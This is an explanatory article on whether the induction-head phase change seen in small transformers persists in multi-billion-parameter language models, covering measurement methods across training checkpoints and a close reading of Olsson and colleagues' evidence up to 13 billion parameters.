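# Does the induction-head phase change persist in multi-billion-parameter language models?

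## What induction heads are and what changes when they form

An induction head is a component of a transformer language model that continues patterns from earlier in the same text. If token B followed token A earlier, then when A occurs again, the head attends to that B and raises the probability that B comes next. Induction heads are absent when a model is initialised and form early in training. In the models where researchers first tracked this process, the heads formed within a narrow window, during which the models also became much better at using long stretches of text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) called this window "the phase change" and compared it to ice melting. The narrower term "induction transition" is safer because training may include other sudden changes.

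### Tokens, loss and training steps

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position it outputs a probability for each possible next token. The loss at that position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Loss is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.3. When the average loss falls by 0.4 nats, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens grows by a factor of about 1.5.

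In each training step, the model processes a batch of text and an optimiser slightly adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. The context length is the number of tokens the model can take into account at once. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models for 10,000 steps on about 10 billion tokens, with a context length of 8,192 tokens. Each batch therefore held roughly a million tokens, or about 120 full contexts. The team saved a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, every 50 steps. Measuring what the heads do requires the weights, so nobody can date a change in those models' heads more precisely than to within about 50 million tokens.

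Each position in a transformer has a vector, the residual stream, which initially encodes the token at that position. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. A layer contains several attention heads in parallel and usually a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. Only the heads move information between positions. A head computes a query from the current position and a key from each position up to and including it, multiplies the query with each key to get a score, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to mix information from those positions and adds the result to the current one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stressed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that attending and copying are separable operations, with one part of the head's weights determining where it attends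 and another determining what it copies.

### The two-head circuit

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads by reverse-engineering small two-layer transformers without MLPs. The circuit needs one head in an earlier layer and one in a later layer. For example, the tokenizer in the later study split the name "Dursleys" into "D", "urs" and "leys". Suppose the name has appeared once and the model has just read "D", "urs" for the second time.

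1. A previous-token head in the earlier layer attends from each position to the one directly before it and writes that token's identity into the stream. The position holding the first "leys" now also carries a record that "urs" came before it.
2. The induction head in the later layer forms its query from the current token, "urs", and its keys from those records. The best match is the position of the first "leys".
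3. The induction head copies the token at that position, which raises the probability of "leys" as the next token.

The copying step depends only on the identity of "leys", which has almost no effect on the matching step. The circuit does not rely on particular tokens or store the fact that "leys" tends to follow "urs", so it works equally well on a name that never occurred in the training data.

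Olsson and colleagues based their working definition on that generality. They fed models a repeated sequence of random tokens and counted a head as an induction head if it both attended to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raised that token's probability (copying). Using random tokens rules out heads that merely attend to words that would plausibly come next. In practice, heads fall along a continuum, with a clear group at the high end. The definition doesn't depend on how the weights produce this behavior, which is useful because the team saw signs of a different circuit in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. In that circuit, the earlier head retrieves the position of the previous occurrence and the later head attends to the position after it.

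### Why one ordinary layer cannot do it

A head computes each attention score using only the position it attends from and the position it might attend to. In the first layer, the position of "leys" contains no information about the token before it, so the query from a later "urs" has nothing to match there. Attending at a fixed distance does not help because the earlier "urs" could be anywhere in the preceding text.

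Elhage and colleagues showed that a single layer can learn a large table of what they call skip-trigrams. Each entry raises the probability of one token when a particular token occurred earlier and another is the present token. Much of the table copies earlier tokens, and in one of their one-layer models 10 of the 12 heads were substantially copying heads. These models therefore have a primitive way of using context, but the entries concern specific tokens and interfere with one another. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay".

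Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved a formal version of the limit in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. The task is to return, at each position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. A one-layer transformer can solve it on inputs of length n only if the product of its number of heads, embedding dimension and bits of numerical precision grows at least in proportion to n. A two-layer transformer can solve it with a constant number of heads, a constant embedding dimension and precision that grows only with the logarithm of n.

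The proof uses the transformer as a way for Alice to send information to Bob. Alice holds k bits, and Bob wants one of them. They write a sequence with a slot before each of Alice's bits. Bob puts a question mark in the slot before the bit he wants, and another question mark ends the sequence. Solving the task at that last position gives Bob his bit. In a one-layer transformer, however, Alice's bits affect the last position only through a weighted average for each head, and she can compute these averages and send them to Bob without knowing his choice. A message that works for every choice Bob might make needs at least k bits, so the averages, and therefore the model, must be large.

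The theorem has limited relevance to real models. For a layer with 12 heads and 768 dimensions (the size Olsson and colleagues used) at, for example, 16-bit precision, the product is near 150,000, far above a context of 8,192 tokens, so the bound does not rule out induction. A better explanation for why the layer's heads fail to learn induction is that the attended position lacks the necessary information, and an experiment supports this. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could blend in the key of the preceding position, which provides the previous-token head's contribution without requiring that head. One-layer models then acquired the in-context learning that they otherwise never developed, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual.

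### One prediction improves and another gets worse

Olsson and colleagues compared a model's loss on each token before and after the transition, using the opening of the first Harry Potter novel. Most of the differences were on tokens that repeat. "The Dursleys" occurs several times in the passage, and after the transition the model is far better at predicting "leys", the last piece of the name. But the loss goes up at "Mrs Potter", which follows two earlier uses of "Mrs Dursley", because the model now puts too much probability on "D".

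Both changes follow from the same rule. Copying improves predictions on average because text repeats its patterns more often than it breaks them, but the average loss doesn't show the cases where copying makes predictions worse. One passage is an anecdote, as the team acknowledged, but it helps because a general improvement in prediction would not be expected to make "Potter" harder to predict.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

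Researchers use "in-context learning" for two different things, and the induction transition has a much firmer connection to one of them.

In the first sense, in-context learning is the fall in loss along the context. Later tokens are easier to predict than early ones because the model has more text to go on. Olsson and colleagues used this sense in their in-context learning score, which is the difference between the average loss at the 50th token and at the 500th. Given as a positive number, the score rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. It then stayed near 0.4 in both two-layer models and models of up to 13 billion parameters.

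The other sense, which GPT-3 made popular, is learning a task from examples in the prompt. For example, a user supplies a few English words with their French translations, then another English word, and the model translates it. Researchers usually measure this few-shot learning as accuracy on a set of tasks.

The in-context learning score, which is the loss difference between early and late tokens, need not move together with few-shot accuracy. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled different groups of heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Few-shot accuracy depended mostly on function-vector heads, whose output carries a representation of the task that the examples show. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while sparing the main function-vector heads reduced accuracy little more than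 disabling heads at random. The in-context learning score depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, where neither group mattered much, although the gap narrowed with size. A jump in this score alone is therefore poor evidence of a jump in few-shot ability.

### Four claims in one phrase

The statement that the phase change persists in large models contains four claims:

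- Induction heads form abruptly.
- The in-context learning score jumps.
- The training loss shows a bump, a short stretch that falls more steeply than the stretches on either side.
- All three happen in the same window.

All four held in the small multi-layer models of the original study. The pattern of losses across individual tokens, which had been shifting in one direction, also changed direction sharply. The four may not always occur together in larger models.

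Olsson and colleagues raised the possibility that induction heads might contribute only part of the jump in the score. Perhaps the window is when a model first learns to make heads in different layers work together, and induction heads are one result among many. A large model has room for many more such combinations, and above some size the others could matter more than induction heads.

A sudden drop in a model's loss does not prove that any one head developed suddenly. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes small transformers trained on a synthetic task, whose loss fell suddenly to almost zero as induction circuits formed. But the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that individual heads in that setting can develop gradually, with mostly additive contributions.

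The loss bump is the easiest sign to miss. It was visible in the original study because the change affected a great many tokens at once. With a context of 8,192 tokens, about 94 per cent of positions lie beyond the 500th, so an improvement at late positions lowers the average loss by nearly the same amount. A model trained on short contexts could undergo the same change in its heads and show a fainter bump. Barez and colleagues warn that most transitions in training are too small to register in the total loss, so a smooth curve does not rule out a transition.

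The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely the timing of two rises can be compared. If both fall between the same pair of checkpoints, they will look simultaneous even if one came well before the other. Even exact simultaneity would not show whether one caused the other or both had a common cause.

### Discrete stages, and the two readings

A discrete stage is an interval of training bounded by changes that are short compared with the intervals between them and that recur across runs. Calling part of a training run a stage is therefore a stronger claim than saying that something changed quickly. Requiring the changes to be short rules out steady improvement that someone has divided into periods for convenience, and requiring them to recur rules out accidents, such as a disturbance from one odd batch of data.

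The induction transition is an imperfect candidate for such a boundary. By the original figures it lasts about 2.5 billion tokens, and Olsson and colleagues place it perhaps 1 to 2 per cent of the way through a large model's training. It is therefore short compared with the training that follows, but about as long as the training that precedes it. It recurred across dozens of models, including small ones trained on a different dataset. However, the team trained each model only once, and all models on a given dataset saw the same text in the same order, so the recurrence is weaker evidence than one might expect from the number of models.

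If the induction-head phase change persists in models with billions of parameters, it may be the only abrupt change in training, occurring near the start, while other abilities emerge gradually or come to do so as models grow. Alternatively, it may be the most visible of several abrupt changes, because repetition is so common in text that using it better lowers the loss on a large share of tokens at once. If there are several, measuring particular abilities or components at closely spaced checkpoints should reveal other short changes that recur across training runs, rather than slow growth. The total loss is not enough to distinguish these possibilities, because many small abrupt gains at different times can add up to a smooth curve.

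## How to measure the transition across checkpoints

To find when the induction transition happens, an analyst runs every saved checkpoint on the same inputs, computes the same scores, and uses one rule to locate the transition on each score's curve over training. Scores on repeated random tokens show whether induction heads have formed, and scores on ordinary text show whether the model has become better at using context. Olsson and colleagues used the same 10,000 passages of ordinary text, each 512 tokens long, for every checkpoint and model.

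### Prefix-matching score

Draw n random tokens and write them twice in a row, which gives 2n positions. Let α(i, j) be the attention that a head pays from position i to position j. A token at position i in the second copy first occurred at i − n, so the token that followed it is at i − n + 1. The prefix-matching score (PS) is the head's average attention to that position over the second copy:

PS = (1/n) × Σ α(i, i − n + 1), summed over i = n + 1, …, 2n

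In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) set n to 50, the value used in a common software library. For models with very short contexts, they set n to half the context length.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose n = 4 and the input is K R T M K R T M. At position 5, the second K, the target is the R at position 2. Suppose the head puts 0.9 of its attention on that R, and 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 on the corresponding targets from positions 6, 7 and 8. The score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.4)/4 = 0.70.

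That figure needs a baseline. A head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would score 0.16 here, because there are so few positions, but only 0.014 with n = 50. Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention and found that, to stand out from chance at the 1 per cent level, a head needs a score of 0.72 with a context of four tokens and 0.16 with 16 tokens.

The input should also begin with the start-of-text marker. Olsson and colleagues noted that without it, some heads that match prefixes in real text score anomalously low.

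The prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends, not how the head affects the output. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that match prefixes well but lower the logit of the token they attend to. Using this score alone would misclassify them as induction heads.

### Copying, or logit attribution

A model first gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Logit attribution estimates how much one head adds to each logit directly:

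C = (z W_O) U

Here z is the information the head has gathered at the current position, W_O is the matrix that writes it into the residual stream, and U is the matrix that turns the stream into logits. Aoyama and colleagues first subtract the mean, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. They then keep the positive contributions to tokens in the test sequence and compare the target token's contribution with the others'.

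The calculation follows only the direct path from the head to the output, so it leaves out anything the head contributes through later layers, which can matter a great deal. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues examined a head that helps with translation. It scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying, while a head that copies literally scored 0.89 on copying. They guessed that later layers process the translation head's output before it affects the prediction. Low attribution is therefore weak evidence that a head does nothing.

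Aoyama and colleagues reported mainly prefix matching because the two scores correlated strongly in the models they studied. That is reasonable for following a curve across checkpoints, but calling particular heads induction heads still requires both scores.

### Accuracy and mean rank of the repeated token

The next two measures concern the whole model. Accuracy is the share of positions in the second copy at which the model's most probable token is the right one. Mean rank is the average place of the right token when the model's predictions are sorted from most to least probable:

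accuracy = (1/n) × Σ 1[top prediction at i = xᵢ]

mean rank = (1/n) × Σ rank(xᵢ)

Both sums run over the second copy, and the bracket equals 1 when the prediction is right and 0 otherwise.

It's better to leave out the first token of the second copy, because the model can't predict that the sequence is about to start again. If that position is included, perfect induction gets only about 49 of 50 positions right. The effect on mean rank is much larger. In a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a random token has an average rank of about 25,000, so one such position in 50 adds about 500 to the mean.

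Accuracy counts only the cases where the model ranks the correct token first, so it doesn't measure improvement below that rank. If the correct token moves from last place to second, mean rank improves greatly but accuracy stays at zero. Consistent with this, Aoyama and colleagues found that accuracy rises later than attention does.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the test. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, used 256-token sequences that contain one random pair, A B, amid filler and end with a second A. Three fully trained models with about a billion active parameters predicted B only 1 to 5 per cent of the time, although all of them contained induction heads. A single earlier occurrence gives the model little evidence that copying will work, much less than a sequence repeated in full.

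### In-context learning score

For ordinary text, let L(k) be the average loss at the k-th token across all passages. Then:

in-context learning score = L(50) − L(500)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an early checkpoint has L(50) = 4.10 and L(500) = 4.00 nats, so its score is 0.10. After the transition the losses are 3.60 and 3.20, and the score is 0.40. Much later the losses are 2.90 and 2.50. The score is still 0.40, although both losses have fallen by 0.70 nats.

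A flat score therefore doesn't mean nothing is changing. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that taking 0.4 nats off a lower starting loss is probably harder, and that other mechanisms may contribute to the reduction later in training. The score can also rise because the model got worse. In small attention-only models, they found that disabling most heads other than induction heads increased in-context learning. Their explanation was that the damage to ordinary prediction left more for the context to supply.

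The same paper defines the score as the 500th token's loss minus the 50th's in one place and the reverse in another. The same improvement can therefore appear as −0.4 or +0.4, and a rising curve can mean improvement or decline. This is most confusing in plots of disabled heads, where removing a helpful head raises the score under the first definition. Comparing the two losses resolves the ambiguity, since later tokens should be easier to predict.

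The choice of positions 50 and 500 is somewhat arbitrary. The slope of loss along the context, dL/d ln k, at each checkpoint provides a check on it. Before the transition, the loss in the original models largely stopped falling at around the 50th token, but afterwards it kept falling past that point. Models with contexts shorter than 500 tokens need a different pair of positions, and their scores are not comparable with the original study's 0.4 nats.

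The score is noisy unless it is averaged over many passages. If single-token losses have a standard deviation of, for illustration, 3 nats, the score's standard error is about 0.04 nats with 10,000 passages and about 0.4 nats with 100, which is as large as the jump itself. Using the same passages at every checkpoint removes some of this noise from the comparison, but not necessarily enough.

### Slope of the loss against log tokens

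To look for a loss bump, take the average loss L at two checkpoints, after T₁ and T₂ tokens of training, and compute:

slope = [L(T₂) − L(T₁)] / [ln T₂ − ln T₁]

A loss bump appears as a dip in this slope. The logarithm is convenient because loss falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

A logarithmic axis can also create a bump. Suppose part of the loss decays as e^(−T/τ), where τ is a constant. Plotted against T, this part flattens from the start. Plotted against ln T, its slope is −(T/τ)e^(−T/τ), which is steepest at T = τ and shallower on both sides. A loss that follows a power law doesn't produce this bump, because it flattens steadily on either axis. A bump that appears only on the logarithmic plot therefore needs more supporting evidence than one that appears on both. Olsson and colleagues reported a bump that appears on both, since the transition was the only stretch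 where the loss curve stopped flattening as training went on.

Changes in the training schedule can also alter the shape of the loss curve. In their small models, the learning rate was still warming up during the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the transition they placed at roughly 1 to 3 billion. A later reduction in weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights, left a slight kink in every model's loss at the same step. The one-layer model showed this kink but no bump, so the schedule alone does not explain the bump in the deeper models.

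### A rule for the emergence point

Each measure now gives a curve, and a date requires a rule. Aoyama and colleagues fit three straight segments joined end to end, for the initial flat stretch, the rise and the plateau. One way to write such a curve is:

f(t) = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − k₁) + d·max(0, t − k₂)

Fitting f means choosing the six constants that bring it closest to the measured scores. The joints k₁ and k₂ are called knots, and the first knot is the emergence point. The slope of the middle segment is the rate at which the score then rises.

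Other researchers have used the steepest point of the curve, or the first checkpoint at which the score passes a threshold. These rules can give different results even on clean data. If a score stays at zero until 1 billion tokens and then climbs in a straight line to 0.8 at 3 billion, the first knot is at 1 billion, but a threshold of 0.2 places the transition at 1.5 billion and a threshold of 0.5 places it at 2.25 billion. If another model starts at the same moment but climbs more slowly, a threshold rule places its transition later, whereas the fit gives the same first knot and a smaller slope.

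The fit returns a knot for any curve, even a gradual one, so a knot is not evidence of an abrupt change. The knot's location also depends on whether t is measured in tokens or log tokens. The fit has six constants, which is a lot to estimate from few checkpoints. Aoyama and colleagues had 30 checkpoints for each model they trained. Their emergence points varied across three random seeds with a standard deviation of 2 to 16 per cent, depending on the configuration.

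The choice of measure can matter more than any of this. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a separate timing formula to each measure. For batches of 16 contexts with 1,024 tokens each, the formulas predict that prefix matching, an attention measure, rises at about 2,900 steps and accuracy at about 9,200. For the much larger batches used to train Pythia, a family of open models, they predict about 410 and 450 steps. A delay between two runs is therefore hard to interpret if one team measured prefix matching and the other measured accuracy.

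### Counting heads above a noise floor

Published curves often show only the highest-scoring head. A single early head can bring that curve close to its plateau while most of the others have yet to form. Counting the heads that pass a threshold avoids this, and Xu does so with a selectivity ratio:

selectivity = attention to the target / [1/(T − k)]

In this formula, T is the number of tokens in the context and k is the number of target positions, so the denominator is the share of attention the target positions would get if the head attended equally to every token. Xu counts a head as part of the induction circuit if its selectivity is at least 50. In three models of the billion-parameter class, disabling the heads at or above this threshold produced at least 94 per cent of the largest drop in induction accuracy that Xu found at any threshold.

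Selectivity also needs a noise floor. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) estimates one by replacing the true target with a random position 500 times at each of five Pythia 1B checkpoints. The 99th percentile of the random values stayed between 1.45 and 2.08, so one threshold can be used for the whole run. The largest random value ranged from 7 to 768, so it varied too much to use as a floor.

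The number of heads above a threshold and the highest selectivity can move in opposite directions. Between steps 20,000 and 80,000, the highest selectivity in Pythia 1B fell from 192 to 152, while the number of heads above the 99th percentile rose from 33 to 43. By the end of training, both changes had reversed.

It is also a mistake to trace only the finished model's induction heads back through earlier checkpoints, because this misses heads that weaken during training. In OLMoE, which activates about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, the two strongest induction heads at the earliest checkpoint had selectivities above 150, but these fell to 3 or less by the end. Screening every head at each checkpoint catches such heads.

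Xu's reported ratios are inconsistent with the formula Xu gives. On a 256-token sequence, the formula cannot exceed 255, because attention cannot exceed 1, but Xu reports values above a million for some previous-token heads. The baseline must therefore sometimes be far below an even share, and may be the head's actual attention to other positions. Until the baseline is known, converting the published ratios back into attention is unreliable.

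With a measured baseline, the two scores could also place the same head's transition at different checkpoints. For example, a hypothetical head might put 0.1 of its attention on the target and spread the other 0.9 over 250 positions, which gives a selectivity of about 28. At a later checkpoint, it still puts 0.1 on the target but puts 0.85 on the first token. If the baseline excludes that token, only 0.05 remains for the other 249 positions, and selectivity rises to about 500, past the threshold of 50, even though attention to the target hasn't increased.

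### Arithmetic and axes

Very early checkpoints need 32-bit arithmetic. Xu found that in Pythia 1B some baseline attention values were too small for the 16-bit format, which rounds them to zero and leaves the selectivity ratio undefined. A gap or an extreme value at the start of a curve may therefore be only a rounding error.

Logarithmic axes distort widths as well as slopes. They give the interval from 1 to 2 billion tokens the same space as the interval from 100 to 200 billion, so a rise that takes 100 billion tokens can look as steep as one that takes 1 billion. Olsson and colleagues had only 14 or 15 checkpoints for their larger models, at doubling intervals, and mostly plotted them on logarithmic axes. It is safer to report the width of a change in tokens, along with the total length of training.

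Steps and tokens are not interchangeable either. Two of those larger models began to process more tokens per step after step 2,048. A run with a larger batch can also reach the transition in fewer steps but after more tokens, so a comparison between runs needs both counts.

### No finer than the two checkpoints around it

If a score is below the threshold at one checkpoint and above it at the next, the data show only that it crossed somewhere between them. A fitted curve may place its knot at a specific step in that interval, but the precision comes from the curve's assumed shape. If the score rises from its floor to its plateau between two checkpoints, the rise could have taken a few steps or the entire interval. Showing that it was narrower than the interval requires checkpoints during the rise. If the score is already high at the first saved checkpoint, the crossing can be dated only to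 some point before that checkpoint.

When checkpoints are far apart, the date of a transition can be uncertain by billions of tokens. In Xu's series for Pythia 1B, the selectivity of head 4 in layer 4 (L4H4) was 3.9 after 1.07 billion tokens and 172 after 6.3 billion, with no checkpoint examined in between. Xu dates the crossing to 6.3 billion tokens, the first checkpoint above the threshold, but it could have happened up to 5.2 billion tokens earlier.

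Another measurement in the same paper narrows the range for the model, though not for this head. No head had passed 50 at 1.07 billion tokens. The noise-floor test included step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens, and by then the strongest head, which Xu does not name, had reached 125. The first induction head in Pythia 1B therefore passed 50 between 1.07 and 2.1 billion tokens, at most a third of the token count that the main series gives.

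## What the original study found in models up to 13 billion parameters

The case for an induction transition in large models starts with a study by Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Most of the detailed evidence comes from models with at most six layers. Only two models have more than a billion parameters, and the team had far fewer checkpoints for those, so a finding can be less well supported for the large models than for the small ones.

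### Thirty-four models in four series

- Small attention-only models have one to six layers and no MLPs.
- Small models with MLPs also have one to six layers.
- Full-scale models are ordinary transformers with 13 million to 13 billion parameters.
- Smeared-key models have one or two layers and a modified attention mechanism, and each has an unmodified control.

The team also trained the small models on a second dataset, made up only of internet books. One such repeat of each small model and one control for each smeared-key model bring the total to 34 models.

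The full-scale series looks like this:

| Layers | Parameters, excluding embeddings | Attention heads | Checkpoints | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 million | 32 | 15 | constant |
| 6 | 42 million | 72 | 15 | constant |
| 10 | 200 million | 200 | 15 | constant |
| 16 | 810 million | 512 | 15 | constant |
| 24 | 2.7 billion | 1,152 | 15 | increased after step 2,048 |
| 40 | 13 billion | 1,600 | 14 | increased after step 2,048 |

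Anthropic used these six models in several projects, and Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) report in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that models in this family trained on 400 billion tokens each. If so, a window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens falls 0.6 to 1.25 per cent of the way through training, a little earlier than the 1 to 2 per cent that Olsson and colleagues estimated. The small models trained on only about 10 billion tokens, so 2.5 billion tokens is a quarter of their training.

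### A jump of at least a quarter of a nat

The in-context learning score rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats in every model with more than one layer. The team also reports that over 75 per cent of the final score formed inside the window. For both statements to be true, the score must have been below 0.1 nats when the window opened, because a rise from 0.15 would make up only 62.5 per cent of the final value.

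The 75 per cent includes the effect of anything else that improved in the same window. Olsson and colleagues mention reading the figure as the share of in-context learning that induction heads provide, but they call this reading naive.

The timing of the jump is less settled than its size. The team put the transition at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in their main text, but at about 1 to 3 billion in their description of the small models. These ranges overlap by only half a billion tokens. Aoyama and colleagues later cited the study's figure as 1 to 3 billion, while Barez and colleagues cited it as 2.5 to 5 billion.

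Prefix-matching scores rose in the same window. The team averaged each head's score over ten test sequences, each made of 25 random tokens repeated four times. For models with more than 100 heads, the published curves cover a sample of 100, chosen with a bias towards high-scoring heads. In the 13-billion-parameter model, that is one head in 16. The sample shows that strong induction heads formed, but it is not enough to count them or determine what share of all heads changed.

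Direct evidence that doesn't depend on timing also shows that the 13-billion-parameter model contains induction heads. The team examined three of its heads closely, and all three passed the test on repeated random tokens. One of them also handles a more abstract pattern. The researchers wrote lines that each paired a month or a color with an animal or a fruit, followed by a number for that kind of pairing. Where the model had to predict the number, the head put about 65 per cent of its attention on the right places in earlier lines of the same kind. In the two largest models, most induction heads are in the first half of the layers, whereas in the small attention-only models they are in the last layer. The distinction between induction heads and other heads is also less clear in the full-scale models.

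### The same score at every size

Olsson and colleagues checked whether their choice of the 50th and 500th tokens explained why two-layer and 13-billion-parameter models scored nearly the same. They measured the drop in loss from various earlier positions to the last token of the context, the 8,192nd. The drop still differed little between models, and the small models' loss fell slightly more from some starting points.

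Large models still predict better than small ones at every position, but they gain most of this advantage within the first ten tokens of the context. After that, the loss falls by roughly the same amount in models of every size. The researchers suggested that a large model already knows much of what a small model has to learn from the passage, which should make further improvement harder. They could not explain why greater ability and greater difficulty would balance so closely. They also considered that the two might hardly interact, if the context mostly supplies information that a model could not have learned in any other way.

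The constant score is some evidence that the transition persists in larger models. If the transition faded with size, one might expect a smaller jump in the larger models, and there is no sign of that over a thousandfold range of parameters. But the score reflects every way a model uses its context, so a constant score doesn't show that induction heads contribute the same amount at every size.

The score of 0.4 nats is not a fixed property of transformers. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained three models on the same 100 billion tokens, using a 36-layer, 3-billion-parameter design as the reference. One was an ordinary model, another started with four layers and grew by copying its own layers, and a third ran a block of its layers twice. Loss fell more between early and late tokens in both unusual models than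 in the ordinary one. The model with the repeated block was still worse at prediction at the end of the context, because its loss started higher. The near-constant score in the original study is therefore a finding about models that Anthropic designed and trained in much the same way.

### A turn in the path of training

Olsson and colleagues also looked for the transition without choosing token positions in advance. For each checkpoint, they recorded the loss on one token from each of 10,000 passages, which shows what the model predicts well and badly at that point in training. They pooled the resulting lists of 10,000 losses from all checkpoints in a group of models and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the lists vary most. Each training run forms a path when plotted on the first two directions.

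In models with more than one layer, the path turns sharply while the in-context learning score rises. This turn is more informative than a speed-up would be, because a model that was only improving faster at the same things would have moved faster along its existing path.

Projecting 10,000 dimensions onto two can make a smooth path look bent, so the comparison with the one-layer model, whose path does not make the turn, is important. The full-scale series lacks this comparison because its smallest model has four layers. The path of its 13-billion-parameter model also consists of only 14 points.

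The team noticed another reversal when they plotted the slope of the loss against the logarithm of tokens. They report that the loss falls more slowly in small models than in large ones before the transition, and faster afterwards. But they then say it is unsurprising that small models learn more quickly early in training, which contradicts this. One of the two statements must be a mistake, so it seems safe to cite only what they have in common, that whether small or large models improve faster changes at about the time of the transition. In the full-scale models, each slope is calculated from a pair of checkpoints, so the timing of this change is only approximate.

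### One checkpoint inside the window, or none

Each small model has 200 checkpoints, and between 40 and 50 of them fall inside the window under either range, so the small models' curves show the rise as it happens.

The checkpoints of the full-scale models fall at steps 32, 64, 128 and so on, doubling up to step 131,072, with one or two more after that. Step 2,048 corresponds to 2.15 billion tokens, or 1,048,576 tokens per step. The checkpoints around the window are then as follows, with a doubled batch as an example of an increase:

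| Step | Tokens at constant batch size | Tokens if the batch doubles after step 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.07 billion | 1.07 billion |
| 2,048 | 2.15 billion | 2.15 billion |
| 4,096 | 4.29 billion | 6.44 billion |
| 8,192 | 8.59 billion | 15.03 billion |

The middle column applies to the four models with up to 810 million parameters. Only one of their checkpoints, at 4.29 billion tokens, lies between 2.5 and 5 billion. They have no checkpoint at either end of that window, so the stated limits can't be direct observations from these models.

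For the 2.7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, Olsson and colleagues say only that the number of tokens per step increased after step 2,048. If it increased by a third or more immediately after that step, the next checkpoint falls beyond 5 billion tokens, so the window contains no checkpoints.

The number of checkpoints suggests how large the increase was. The 13-billion-parameter model has only one checkpoint after step 131,072. If it trained on 400 billion tokens and this last checkpoint marks the end of training, before the next doubling at step 262,144, then the average step after step 2,048 held between 1.5 and 3.1 million tokens. A single increase to that level would put the checkpoint at step 4,096 between 5.3 and 8.5 billion tokens, outside the window. This inference rests on incomplete information, and an increase in several stages could still have left one checkpoint inside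 the window.

The team's general description implies that the 13-billion-parameter model's score was still low at 2.15 billion tokens. If so, and if the score reached its plateau by the next checkpoint, the rise took at most 2.15 billion tokens at constant batch size, or 4.3 billion with a doubled batch. If it took one more checkpoint, the limits are 6.4 and 12.9 billion. Even 12.9 billion tokens is only 3.2 per cent of a 400-billion-token run, so the rise was short compared with the training that came after it.

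These checkpoints do not support a more precise conclusion. They are slightly more informative if the large models changed at 1 to 3 billion tokens, as the small ones did, because the checkpoints at 1.07 and 2.15 billion tokens both fall inside that range and come before any change in batch size. However, two points are still too few to show the shape of a curve.

The order of events is uncertain too. In the large models, induction heads could have formed a billion tokens before or after the score rose without the checkpoints showing it. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged this, noting that it is less surprising for the two events to coincide when there are only 15 checkpoints.

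### The loss bump at this resolution

The spacing between checkpoints weakens the evidence for the loss bump most. The team computed the published loss curves by running the saved checkpoints on the same 10,000 tokens, not from training logs, which normally record the loss at every step. The loss curve of the 13-billion-parameter model therefore also has 14 points.

Plotting those points against tokens can hide a transition. The interval from 2.15 to 4.29 billion tokens is twice as long as the one before it, so the loss would have to fall by more than twice as much for the curve to stop flattening. For example, the loss might fall by 0.3 nats from 1.07 to 2.15 billion tokens. If it would have fallen by another 0.3 nats over the next interval without a transition, and a transition lowered it by an extra 0.25 nats, the total drop would be 0.55 nats. That is less than the 0.6 needed, so the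 curve would appear to keep flattening despite the transition.

On a logarithmic axis, equal drops in loss per doubling make a straight line, so the extra 0.25 nats would appear as a bump. But some smooth declines also produce a bump on such an axis. If Anthropic kept the training logs, they would show the shape of the loss curve at 13 billion parameters without any new checkpoints, though not what the heads were doing.

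### Scheduled changes close to the window

A sudden change in a training curve can come from a change in training settings. Olsson and colleagues say in their main text that the window does not appear to match any scheduled change in learning rate, warm-up or weight decay. This is a little too strong for the small models, because their warm-up of 1.5 billion tokens overlaps with the transition. The one-layer model shows that warm-up alone cannot produce a transition, but it could still affect when the transition starts and how steep it is.

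In the two largest models, the batch size, measured in tokens per step, increases at 2.15 billion tokens, just before the transition window opens. A larger batch averages out more of the noise in each update, which can temporarily lower the loss by itself. The four smaller full-scale models went through the transition without a change in batch size, so the increase does not cause the transition. But it may have affected when the transition happened or how long it lasted. Aoyama and colleagues later found that batch size shifts the emergence point while model size does not. Comparing the 810-million-parameter model with the 13-billion-parameter model therefore mixes the effects of model size and batch size, and batch size, which the team did not set out to study, may matter more for timing.

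### Moving the transition with smeared keys

So far all the evidence is about things that happen together. With the smeared-key models, the team made induction heads easier to form and watched whether the jump in the score moved as well. The blended key at position j is:

k′ⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Here α is a number that each head learns, and σ converts it into a share between 0 and 1. When the share is 1, the head is ordinary. A smaller share mixes in more of the preceding key, which makes a separate previous-token head unnecessary.

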